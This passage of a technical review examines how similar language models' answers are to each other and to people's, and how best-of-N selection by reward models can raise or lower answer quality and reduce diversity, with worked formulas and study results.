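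Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated how close the distance between models (D_inter) is to the distance within a model (D_intra), using random pairs of answers (D_random) as the far end of the scale:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N is 1 if answers from different models are as alike as answers from one model, and 0 if they are no more alike than random pairs. N was 0.91 when similarity was measured with embeddings, but 0.51 on one measure of shared wording and 0.12 when comparing how answers open. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

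However, the 0.91 depends heavily on the baseline, because the random pairs mostly answer different prompts. Their average distance was 0.895, compared with 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model. Using another embedding model, Schaeffer and colleagues found a distance of about 0.30 between answers with different ideas on the same prompt. If that distance held here, using it as the baseline would lower N to (0.30 − 0.176) / (0.30 − 0.101) = 0.62.

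The comparison over time doesn't depend on this choice. Across five model families from 2024 to 2026, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Similarity within a model and similarity between models can therefore move in opposite directions, and using one term for both, such as "hivemind", hides this.

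### Does rewording the prompt add ideas?

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that developers need to address repetition during training, because min-p sampling left most of it in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other ways of changing the answers. They tried five new wordings of the metaphor prompt on the same 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective wording described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the average effective rank of the embeddings from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models.

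The evidence for more ideas is weaker. With the best wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

Rewording may still add ideas that that result missed, because the labelling kept only ideas that appeared in at least ten of the 100 sampled answers. The share of answers that didn't fit any idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these answers may contain new ideas, and others may be incoherent. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so they can't tell how useful the added variety would be to a reader.

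Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a month after the reanalysis. They don't cite the reanalysis, but they soften the three disputed claims. They now describe the two clusters as visually prominent regions of a plot, say that answers to different prompts are not a matched baseline, and present training as one part of the solution, alongside sampling methods. The similarity figures are unchanged.

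### How alike are people's answers?

Changing the threshold from 0.8 to, say, 0.85 would still not show whether models are less diverse than people. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. If 85% of people also chose that metaphor, the models would be reflecting human habits, but if only 30% did, the models would be narrowing the range of human answers.

A small study could settle this for one prompt. If 100 people answered and half chose the river, the standard error would be 5 percentage points, small enough to rule out a true share of 85%. The researcher would label people's and models' answers by the same rule, so the comparison wouldn't require interpreting an embedding similarity of 0.8.

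Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a dataset in which volunteers wrote roughly three answers to each prompt. They drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models and used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

| Two answers from | Average similarity |
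|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because no one asked the same person to answer 50 times. In this comparison, the models' answers were more alike than people's by 0.093. People's answers were more alike in only one of the 13 languages, Basque. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, which makes their answers look more diverse than they are.

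The models' answers were also about four times as long as the volunteers'. To check whether length explains the gap between one model and different people, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters. With a second embedding model, the gap fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. They did not repeat this check for different models, so length could explain more of the 0.093 gap there.

Differences in quality could matter too, because poor answers can raise measured diversity. Three volunteers may produce one careful answer, one joke and one that misunderstands the question. The study doesn't match the human and model answers for quality. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the prompt alone explains the models' similarity. It also suggests that the figure of 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas may partly reflect a writing style that models share, although the two studies used different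 prompts.

According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks were more alike than people's, even after they controlled for differences in the structure of the answers.

### Why human answers are hard to collect

Researchers can no longer assume that people recruited online write their own answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

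*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents who use language models, shows how such use would distort a baseline. On a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, answers written by language models had an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for human answers. The model-written answers covered a median of four themes each, while human answers covered one, but the model-written answers expressed their themes in more similar ways.

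If such answers get into a human sample, they will probably make people look more alike and so hide part of the gap between people and models. Attention checks, proof of how each answer was written, and supervised writing sessions would help, but all of these add to the cost.

### Comparing a model with a target

Where human answers already exist, researchers can test whether a model is more or less diverse than the people it is meant to represent. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, do this with the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is what pairwise agreement estimates. They call it the collision probability, C, and divide the model's by the target's:

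R = C(model) / C(target)

R is 1 if the model is as diverse as the target, above 1 if it repeats itself more, and below 1 if it is more diverse. Suppose 50% of people compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a weaver. Their collision probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that gives these answers 80%, 10% and 10% of the time has a collision probability of 0.66, so R is 0.66 / 0.38, or about 1.74.

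A model can have an R of 1 without giving the same answers as people. A model that chose the weaver 50% of the time, the thief 30% and the river 20% would also have an R of 1, although it reversed people's preferences.

The researchers tested four small models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, meaning their answers had about a third to two thirds as many effective choices as those of people in the same group. The smaller Qwen model's ratio was closest to 1 at this stage.

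The researchers also compared the models with people who had solved programming problems. Because few programs match exactly, the researchers replaced matching with a similarity score based on the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. Median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less diverse than people, and both Qwen models were more diverse.

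The Qwen result may partly reflect faulty programs. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Wrong programs can differ in many ways, which would make the models look more diverse. The result still shows that low diversity isn't universal, but the Qwen models may not have found more ways to solve the problems.

Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. On the surveys, all four models' ratios stayed within 10% of 1 after training on more than roughly 3,000 answers. Training on small amounts of data could first move a ratio further from 1. The smaller Qwen model's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it fell.

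There is a mathematical reason to expect this improvement. Fine-tuning reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the model's probabilities fit the target's, and Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

In the metaphor example, the divergence is 0.23, so the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.48. They actually differ by 0.28. As the divergence approaches zero, the difference in diversity must also approach zero.

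This only helps if the researcher has answers from the people whose diversity the model should match. Survey designers choose whom to sample, but a prompt for a metaphor doesn't specify a group. Members of the public might choose the river often and published poets might avoid it, so the same model could be too repetitive by one group's standard and diverse enough by the other's.

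## Does picking the highest-scored answer give people a better one?

Best-of-N helps as long as the answers with the very highest scores are actually better. As N grows, the chosen answer tends to come from a smaller fraction at the top of the score ranking, so a flaw in the scoring that hardly matters at N = 4 can undo the whole gain at N = 64.

### Quality that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. In best-of-N, a smaller model scored N answers, and the gold model then scored the one with the highest score. As N grew, the gold score rose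 and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is called overoptimisation.

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by a distance d instead of by N. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answers that selection returns and the answers the model gives on a single draw. Without ties, best-of-N returns an answer at quantile u of the score ranking N u^(N−1) times as often as a single draw does. The distance is the average logarithm of that ratio over the returned answers. Because log u averages −1/N among them,

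d = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 0.19 for N = 2, 0.64 for N = 4, 1.20 for N = 8 and 3.17 for N = 64. In these terms, the gold score's gain under best-of-N followed the curve

gain = α√d − βd

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form using results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. The curve peaks where √d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the peak's distance. If quality peaked at N = 8, for example, the whole gain would be gone by about N = 335.

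Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly improved on chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out the role of the training data more exactly. With M comparisons, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, d)

so stronger selection stops paying off once d reaches about log M. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. It also implies that extra data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. The exact ceiling also depends on how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. The grader in these experiments was again a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters.

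### Why a small fault can undo the gain

Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at score quantile u, so that Q(0.98) is the quality of answers that outscore 98% of the others. An answer at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N answers can be the winner. The expected quality of the returned answer is therefore

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

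Suppose quality rises steadily with the score, so that Q(u) = u, up to the 98th percentile. Above that, the reward model has a fault and the answers have a quality of only 0.3.

| N | Chance that the pick comes from the top 2% | Expected quality | Expected quality without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
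| 64 | 73% | 0.48 | 0.98 |

At N = 64, the user would do slightly better with a random answer. As N grows further, expected quality approaches 0.3.

Ordinary checks of the reward model would hardly reveal the problem. If every answer had exactly the quality Q(u), the reward model would order 97% of random pairs correctly, and its within-prompt correlation with quality would be 0.94. These checks average over all answers, so the top-scored 2% get a weight of only 2%, whereas best-of-64 picks from them 73% of the time.

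*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to prove that V(N) cannot change direction more times than Q(u). An extra draw matters only if it outscores the best answer so far, so if average quality never falls as the score rises, a larger N can't lower V(N). A decline in V(N) therefore means that Q(u) falls somewhere.

There is also a version for a finite pool. With K answers sorted from the lowest score to the highest, and r_j the human rating of the answer in place j, the expected rating of the best of N answers drawn from the pool is

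V(N) = Σ_j C(j − 1, N − 1) r_j / C(K, N)

For the six metaphors about time, this gives 3.57 for N = 1, 3.88 for N = 2 and 3.90 for N = 6. Nearly all of the gain comes from the second draw, because two draws are usually enough to avoid the off-topic answer.

### How the reward model's errors matter

A very high score can mean an answer is very good or that the reward model has badly overrated it. Which explanation is more likely depends on how often large errors occur. Suppose half the answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. Each score is the answer's quality plus a random error of about one point. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is good under three error distributions.

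| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

When errors are normally distributed, an extra point on an already large error is very unlikely, so a high score is strong evidence of quality. Laplace errors have exponential tails, so an extra point is just as unlikely however large the error already is, and the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises. With heavy tails, an error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

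Gui and colleagues prove how best-of-N behaves as N grows, assuming that quality has upper and lower limits and that scoring errors don't depend on quality. The quality of the chosen answer approaches the best possible with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to that of a random pick with heavy-tailed errors. The rule that recovery equals the within-prompt correlation assumes normal distributions, so it can't predict a decline.

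In the simulations, which went up to N = 512, sufficiently heavy-tailed errors made the quality of the chosen answer decline at every correlation between score and quality tested. A higher correlation made the decline smaller and moved it to a larger N. With only slightly heavy tails (30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Quality that rises up to the largest N tested may therefore still fall beyond it. For example, a fault that affects only the top 0.1% of answers changes about 3% of picks at N = 32 but 63% at N = 1,000.

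Even normal errors can cause a decline if they are larger for bad answers. The highest scores then go mostly to bad answers that the reward model overrated, and best-of-N can do worse than a random pick. This seems plausible for a reward model that saw few strange answers in training. In one simulation where best-of-N failed this way, the reward model still ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

### How often quality falls in practice

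To see how common such failures are, Gui and colleagues reused the public answer pools that Frick and colleagues had collected for their benchmark. The pools have 32 answers per prompt and cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on these five tasks, giving 65 combinations of model and task. The answers with scores in the top eighth were worse than average in only six combinations, all involving code.

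With Eurus-RM-7B, one of the six reward models, correctness peaked at N = 2 and then fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, it fell as soon as N exceeded 1. By N = 32, it had dropped 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Nemotron-340B is by far the largest of these models, so size alone doesn't prevent the decline.

The researchers also drew 256 answers per problem on two sets of mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. Correctness showed no clear decline as N grew when the models were given both the question and the answer. For one model given only the answer, correctness on the harder set peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. The missing question doesn't seem to be the cause, because there was no clear decline when the researchers masked the question but kept the chat format.

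Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found declines more easily in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama 3.2 3B, and accuracy fell at large N with all three reward models they tried on school mathematics. Two had only about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, and the third was an older model from the OpenAssistant project. Failures therefore look rare for stronger reward models at moderate N, but not for small or old ones at large N.

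All of these tests measure whether an answer is correct, not how people rate it. The failure rate could be quite different for open-ended answers such as metaphors, because their quality, unlike the correctness of a program, depends on the reader.

### Limiting N or choosing less greedily

The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller N. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to decide whether to cap N and at what value, then tested the cap on the other half. Compared with always using N = 32, caps raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and 0.85 points across all 65. They used the quality of the highest-scored answers to predict where a cap would help, but the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy worked about as well. A team that already measures within-prompt accuracy can therefore use it as a reasonable warning sign.

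Another approach, soft best-of-N, makes the choice less strict by picking answer i from the pool with probability proportional to e^(λ r_i), where r_i is its reward score. At λ = 0 the pick is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. For the six metaphors with λ = 1, the top-scored river metaphor has a 29% chance, the thief metaphor 12% and the off-topic answer under 1%. The expected human rating is 3.86, slightly lower than the 3.90 for ordinary best-of-6, in this example where the reward model makes no mistake at the top of its ranking. Doubling every score makes the choice stricter, which doesn't happen with ordinary best-of-N, so λ has to suit the reward model's scale.

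In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose HedgeTune, a method for setting λ or N. It uses a sample of answers with known reward scores and true quality to find the setting at which more selection stops raising quality. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. The average number of draws can be any value above 1, so it can be adjusted more finely than N, which must be a whole number.

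The first test of soft best-of-N used 60,000 answers to one prompt, with scores altered so that a higher score meant lower quality among the top-ranked answers. When this affected only the top 5%, well-tuned soft best-of-N gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from roughly N = 50. The second test used small reward models trained on preferences from AlpacaRM, a larger reward model whose scores were treated as the true reward. Soft best-of-N matched the peak of ordinary best-of-N without the later decline. When the small model's rankings consistently conflicted with AlpacaRM's, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

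HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose quality is 0 below the median score, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 again up to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. Expected quality under best-of-N then rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at about N = 45, and climbs back to 0.63 at N = 1,000. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction only once as the score percentile rises, and few real reward models are likely to be as erratic as this example. But it is safer to plot quality for several values of N than to trust a single solution.

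### Penalising unusual answers

Pessimistic selection lowers an answer's score when the reward model is likely to be unreliable. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network's predictions tend to be worse for unusual answers, so Yu and colleagues subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each method's best N and at N = 512.

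| Task | Reward score: best N | N = 512 | Reward score with penalty: best N | N = 512 | Penalty alone: best N | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tasks, although the network was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems. On the two harder tasks, however, using the penalty alone to pick the most typical answer worked better than combining it with the reward score.

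Part of the benefit may come from filtering out answers in the wrong format. The prompt asked for the final answer in a set format, and in an example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty on unusual answers moved a long answer without that format from first place to 996th out of 1,000. The method may also suit mathematics better than creative writing. If most metaphors about time mention rivers, the penalty would probably lower the score of one that compares time to a thief.

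### Judging by win rate

Some disagreement about best-of-N comes from different definitions of success. Earlier theoretical work used expected quality and found best-of-N worse than more complicated methods. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats a single ordinary answer, with ties counting as half. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves a win rate as good as any method that uses the same samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor.

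The difference arises because a win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss. A win rate works well for comparing chatbots by votes, but it is less suitable where a rare, very bad answer does serious harm.

A large N can still lower the win rate. If the reward model ranks a share ε of random pairs in the wrong order, the bound on the loss includes a term that grows as N × ε × log(1/ε). The remedy is to draw N answers and return a random one from the top N/M, with M fixed. Increasing N then makes the estimate of the cut-off more precise without making the selection stricter. In the example with the fault in the top 2%, choosing at random from the top eighth gives an expected quality of about 0.83 when N is large, compared with a peak of 0.79 for best-of-N.

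These guarantees are of little use for today's reward models, which predict human preferences too inaccurately. With ε = 0.3, the term for best-of-N already exceeds 1 at N = 3, and a win rate can't fall by more than 1. The method may still work well, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

### Predicting the gain in human ratings

Unlike these studies, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, work with human ratings. Their method, PACE, uses a small set of answers that several people have rated to predict how much human ratings will improve when selection by a score becomes slightly stronger:

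gain ≈ A√d + Bd

This has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted, with A = α and B = −β. Choi and colleagues derive it for gentle selection, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(t × score) for a small t. Soft best-of-N approaches this rule when the pool is large.

The first coefficient is

A = √2 × (correlation between scores and human ratings) × (standard deviation of human ratings)

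so selection helps more when scores track ratings well and when there are real differences in quality to exploit. The second coefficient describes how the gain bends. With h for an answer's human rating minus the average, and z for its score in standard deviations from the mean,

B = mean(h z²) − ⅔ × mean(h z) × mean(z³)

The first part is negative if answers with very high or very low scores tend to be worse than average. The second part corrects for a lopsided distribution of scores. If A is positive and B is negative, the gain starts to level off. If the correlation is 0.4, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and B is −0.2, the predicted gain at d = 0.10 is 0.566 × 0.316 − 0.02 = 0.16 points.

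Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the other 70%, repeating this with 50 random splits. The table shows the average results at d = 0.10, the strongest selection in their main tests. Each dataset has its own rating scale.

| Ratings | Score used for selection | Actual gain | Error with A and B | Error with A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
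| Summaries (SummEval) | One human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations (WMT) | One human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories (OpenMEVA) | One human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The errors are 4% to 17% of the gain, which is small enough to decide whether selection is worthwhile. The largest relative error is for GPT-4o, the only automatic score in the table. In the other three rows, one person's ratings were the score and the average of the other raters' ratings was the target. In further tests on the summaries, which used a reward model and an open-weight AI judge as scores, including B reduced the error by about a quarter.

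Most of these tests pool items from many prompts. As with other pooled correlations, differences between prompts can make A too high to predict the gain from best-of-N accurately.

### Why PACE doesn't cover best-of-N

Best-of-N also selects too strongly to fall within the tested range. Even at N = 2, the smallest possible N, its distance is 0.19, almost twice the limit of 0.10. If scores follow a normal distribution, picking the better of two answers raises the average score by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 for gentle selection at d = 0.10.

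The paper's appendix treats this as a limit on the method. It shows that best-of-N weights answers by their rank rather than the size of their score, so the formula for the gain doesn't strictly apply, and two selection rules with the same distance can produce different gains. It also corrects the distance for ties. If many answers share the top score, best-of-N often chooses among them at random, which weakens the selection.

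Even with this correction, only 4 of the 2,101 best-of-N cases that Choi and colleagues examined fell within the tested range. All four had N = 2 and used expert ratings of summaries, where 85% to 89% of the items shared the highest score. The formula overestimated the gain in these cases by 0.020 on average. When selection is stronger, they recommend weakening it, for instance by sometimes returning a random answer, or testing the chosen answers directly. They make no prediction for N = 16 or N = 64.

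### Human evidence for large N

Studies of best-of-N usually have another model grade the chosen answers, so there is little direct human evidence for large N. *West-of-N* (2024), for example, used specially trained rating models and GPT-4 to compare best-of-N picks with single answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used two existing reward models to score the best of eight answers. If the grader and the reward model that picked the answer share a bias, such as a bias toward confident wording, the measured gain will be too high.

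*WebGPT* (2021) contains one of the few direct comparisons. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, and people preferred the highest-scored of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. Picking from many answers can therefore give people one they like better, at least for factual questions with cited sources. This single comparison can't show whether picking from 16 answers would have worked as well or better.

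A single experiment could measure the whole curve. For each of 100 prompts, a researcher could draw 64 answers and have people rate the eight with the highest scores, plus four chosen at random from the rest. The finite-pool formula would then give an estimate for every N up to 64. The top eight contain the pick 91% of the time at N = 16 and always at N = 64, so most of the ratings would go to the answers most likely to be picked.

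Five ratings per answer would make 6,000 ratings in total, about a third as many as Jiang and colleagues collected for single answers. If the true quality of answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and individual ratings vary by 1 point, the difference between N = 16 and N = 64 would have a standard error of about 0.06 points on a five-point scale. That is precise enough to detect a fall like the one in the example with the faulty top 2%, but not a very slight decline.

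## What does choosing by reward do to diversity?

Suppose a system draws 16 answers to "Write a metaphor about time" and returns the one with the highest reward score. This method, called best-of-N, can give each user a slightly better answer but give nearly all of them the same idea. A study can miss this, depending on which answers it compares.

- Variety within the pool is how much the 16 answers differ from one another.
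- Variety among returned answers is how much the chosen answers differ when many people send the same prompt and the system draws a new pool for each of them.
- Variety across prompts is how much the metaphor differs from the system's answers to other prompts, such as a request for a recipe.

Choosing by reward can remove almost all the variety among the answers returned for the same prompt, even if variety across prompts stays the same. For example, a system that gives everyone the same river metaphor and the same soup recipe still gives very different answers to the two requests. The variety within the pool doesn't change, because the model writes all 16 answers before the choice.

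Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, found no consistent loss of diversity when they returned the better of two answers (best-of-2), but they measured only variety across prompts. They divided the number of different words in all the answers by the total number of words. With selection, this ratio rose by about 3% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 4% to 6% for Phi-3-mini. Verma and colleagues argue that users experience this kind of variety, which may be true of one person who asks many different questions but not of a class of students who all ask for the same metaphor. Best-of-2 is also the weakest form of best-of-N, so the result is weak evidence about larger N.

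### How an idea disappears

Suppose 60% of a model's metaphors about time use a river, and the reward model scores every river metaphor above all others. If the system returns the highest-scoring of N answers, it returns a different metaphor only when none of the N uses a river, which has a probability of 0.4^N. That probability is 40% for N = 1, 2.6% for N = 4, and about one in 2.3 million for N = 16, even though 99.97% of sets of 16 answers contain at least one metaphor that doesn't use a river.

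Real reward models probably don't separate ideas so cleanly. Let m(u) be the share of other ideas among answers at score quantile u. The formula used earlier for expected quality then gives the chance of returning another idea:

∫₀¹ m(u) N u^(N−1) du

The table compares three patterns. In all of them, other ideas make up 40% of single draws.

| N | Every river scores higher | Other ideas fall steadily from 80% at the lowest scores to 0% at the highest | Other ideas fall steadily from 60% to 20% |
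|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 16% | 28% |
| 16 | almost 0% | 4.7% | 22% |
| 64 | almost 0% | 1.2% | 21% |

As N grows, the chance of choosing an answer that doesn't use the river idea approaches the share of such answers among the very highest-scored ones. A reward model that gives top scores to some thief and weaver answers therefore preserves some variety, even if it favours river answers on average.

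Diversity can fall even if the reward model predicts preferences correctly. Suppose 55% of readers prefer any river answer to any thief answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, their scores should differ by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If every river answer scores 0.2 more than every thief answer, best-of-N never returns a thief answer from a pool that contains a river answer. The 45% of readers who prefer thief answers rarely see one. A single score per answer can't show that readers differ, or that a tenth river answer is worth less than the first.

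*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N returns only answers that the original model wrote. Selection can't add ideas, but it can make a minority idea much more common. If 25% of answers use a thief and the reward model scores thieves highest, best-of-16 returns a thief 99% of the time. Diversity is still low, with the thief replacing the river as the dominant idea.

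The same problem arises when a system returns several answers at once. In the example with six metaphors, the three with the highest reward are all river metaphors, and their average human rating is 3.87. The best river, the thief and the weaver (A, D and E) offer three different ideas and have a slightly higher average rating of 3.90. But the three rivers look clearly better by reward, averaging 2.0 compared with 1.4 for the varied set.

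### Do people's preferences favour typical text?

Reward models might favour common ideas because the people who label their training data do. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this preference typicality bias. According to Skobelev and colleagues, it found that annotators tend to favour answers that are more probable under a base model, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

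A standard formula shows how training on such rewards could reduce diversity. Many training methods aim for a model that gives answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. Suppose annotators' taste for typical text adds α log π_ref(y) to the reward. For equally good answers, the result is

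π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, a model that starts with 50% rivers, 30% thieves and 20% weavers ends up with 66%, 24% and 11%. That is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.5. Best-of-N with this reward would reduce diversity more, because among equally good answers it would always return the most probable one.

In Jiang and colleagues' data, people tended to prefer the more probable of two answers to the same prompt, which is consistent with typicality bias. But the more probable answers may also be clearer and more competent, and people may prefer them for that reason. *Verbalized Sampling* matched answers for correctness, which removes only part of this problem because two correct answers can still differ in clarity or style.

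Low diversity may have other causes. Skobelev and colleagues cite work showing that common combinations of rewards and penalties can by themselves concentrate a model's answers. A model can also lose much of its diversity before it sees any preference data.

### How much diversity is gone before selection?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced this loss through 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published the intermediate stages of training. Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows how each stage changed the average cosine distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

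| Model line | Training on example answers | Training on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

For the Think models, nearly all of the loss of diversity came from training on example answers written by two other language models. Typicality bias in Olmo's own preference data can't explain that loss, although the examples may reflect the effects of how those two models were trained.

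The Instruct line started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and regained some when it trained on examples from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two lines to the data. But the lines also started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more sources.

Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers compared the loss of diversity among all answers with the loss among correct ones. About 83% of the loss remained among correct answers on a test of following instructions, and 57% to 64% on mathematics. On two programming tests, the figures were 38% and less than 10%, so most of the diversity lost there was among programs that didn't work.

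Stories have no answer key, so the same split isn't possible. The average distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and their Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons. Some of the base model's variety may have come from incoherent stories, which few readers would want.

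Across all tasks, the average Vendi score of 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Choosing the best of 16 by reward therefore often means picking from only a few distinct answers.

### NoveltyBench's two scores

Counting ideas alone gives credit for nonsense, so several benchmarks measure quality and diversity together. NoveltyBench reports two scores for ten answers to a prompt. *Distinct* is the number of idea groups. *Utility* adds up the quality of the new ideas, with less weight for later answers:

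utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ_i p^(i−1) × n_i × u_i

Here k is the number of answers, and n_i is 1 if answer i brings a new idea and 0 if it repeats one. The quality u_i runs from 1 to 10. The patience p is the chance that a user asks for another answer after reading one. Zhang and colleagues set p at 0.8; if it were zero, only the first answer would count. Claude 3 Opus had an average *distinct* score of 2.04, so its ten answers typically contained about two ideas. Its *utility* was 2.67.

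The grouping relies on a small classifier trained on human judgments. People labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or not, and the researchers trained the classifier on 1,000 of them (*Creative Preference Optimization*, 2025). Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that it was 79% accurate on held-out pairs and 88% accurate on 100 pairs they labelled themselves from Jiang and colleagues' dataset.

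The quality score comes from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model that Zhang and colleagues chose because it was among the best on the first RewardBench. However, elaborate formatting often made this older model score answers wrongly on RM-Bench.

This makes the measure partly circular. If the reward model undervalues unusual answers, a model that writes them gets a lower *utility*, even if readers like the answers. In this invented example, each model writes ten metaphors, and the repetitive model gives its two ideas first.

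| | Repetitive model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|
| *Distinct* | 2 | 10 |
| Quality of each new idea, according to readers | 9 | 9 |
| Quality of each new idea, according to the reward model | 9 | 3.5 |
| *Utility* with readers' scores | 3.63 | 9.00 |
| *Utility* with the reward model's scores | 3.63 | 3.50 |

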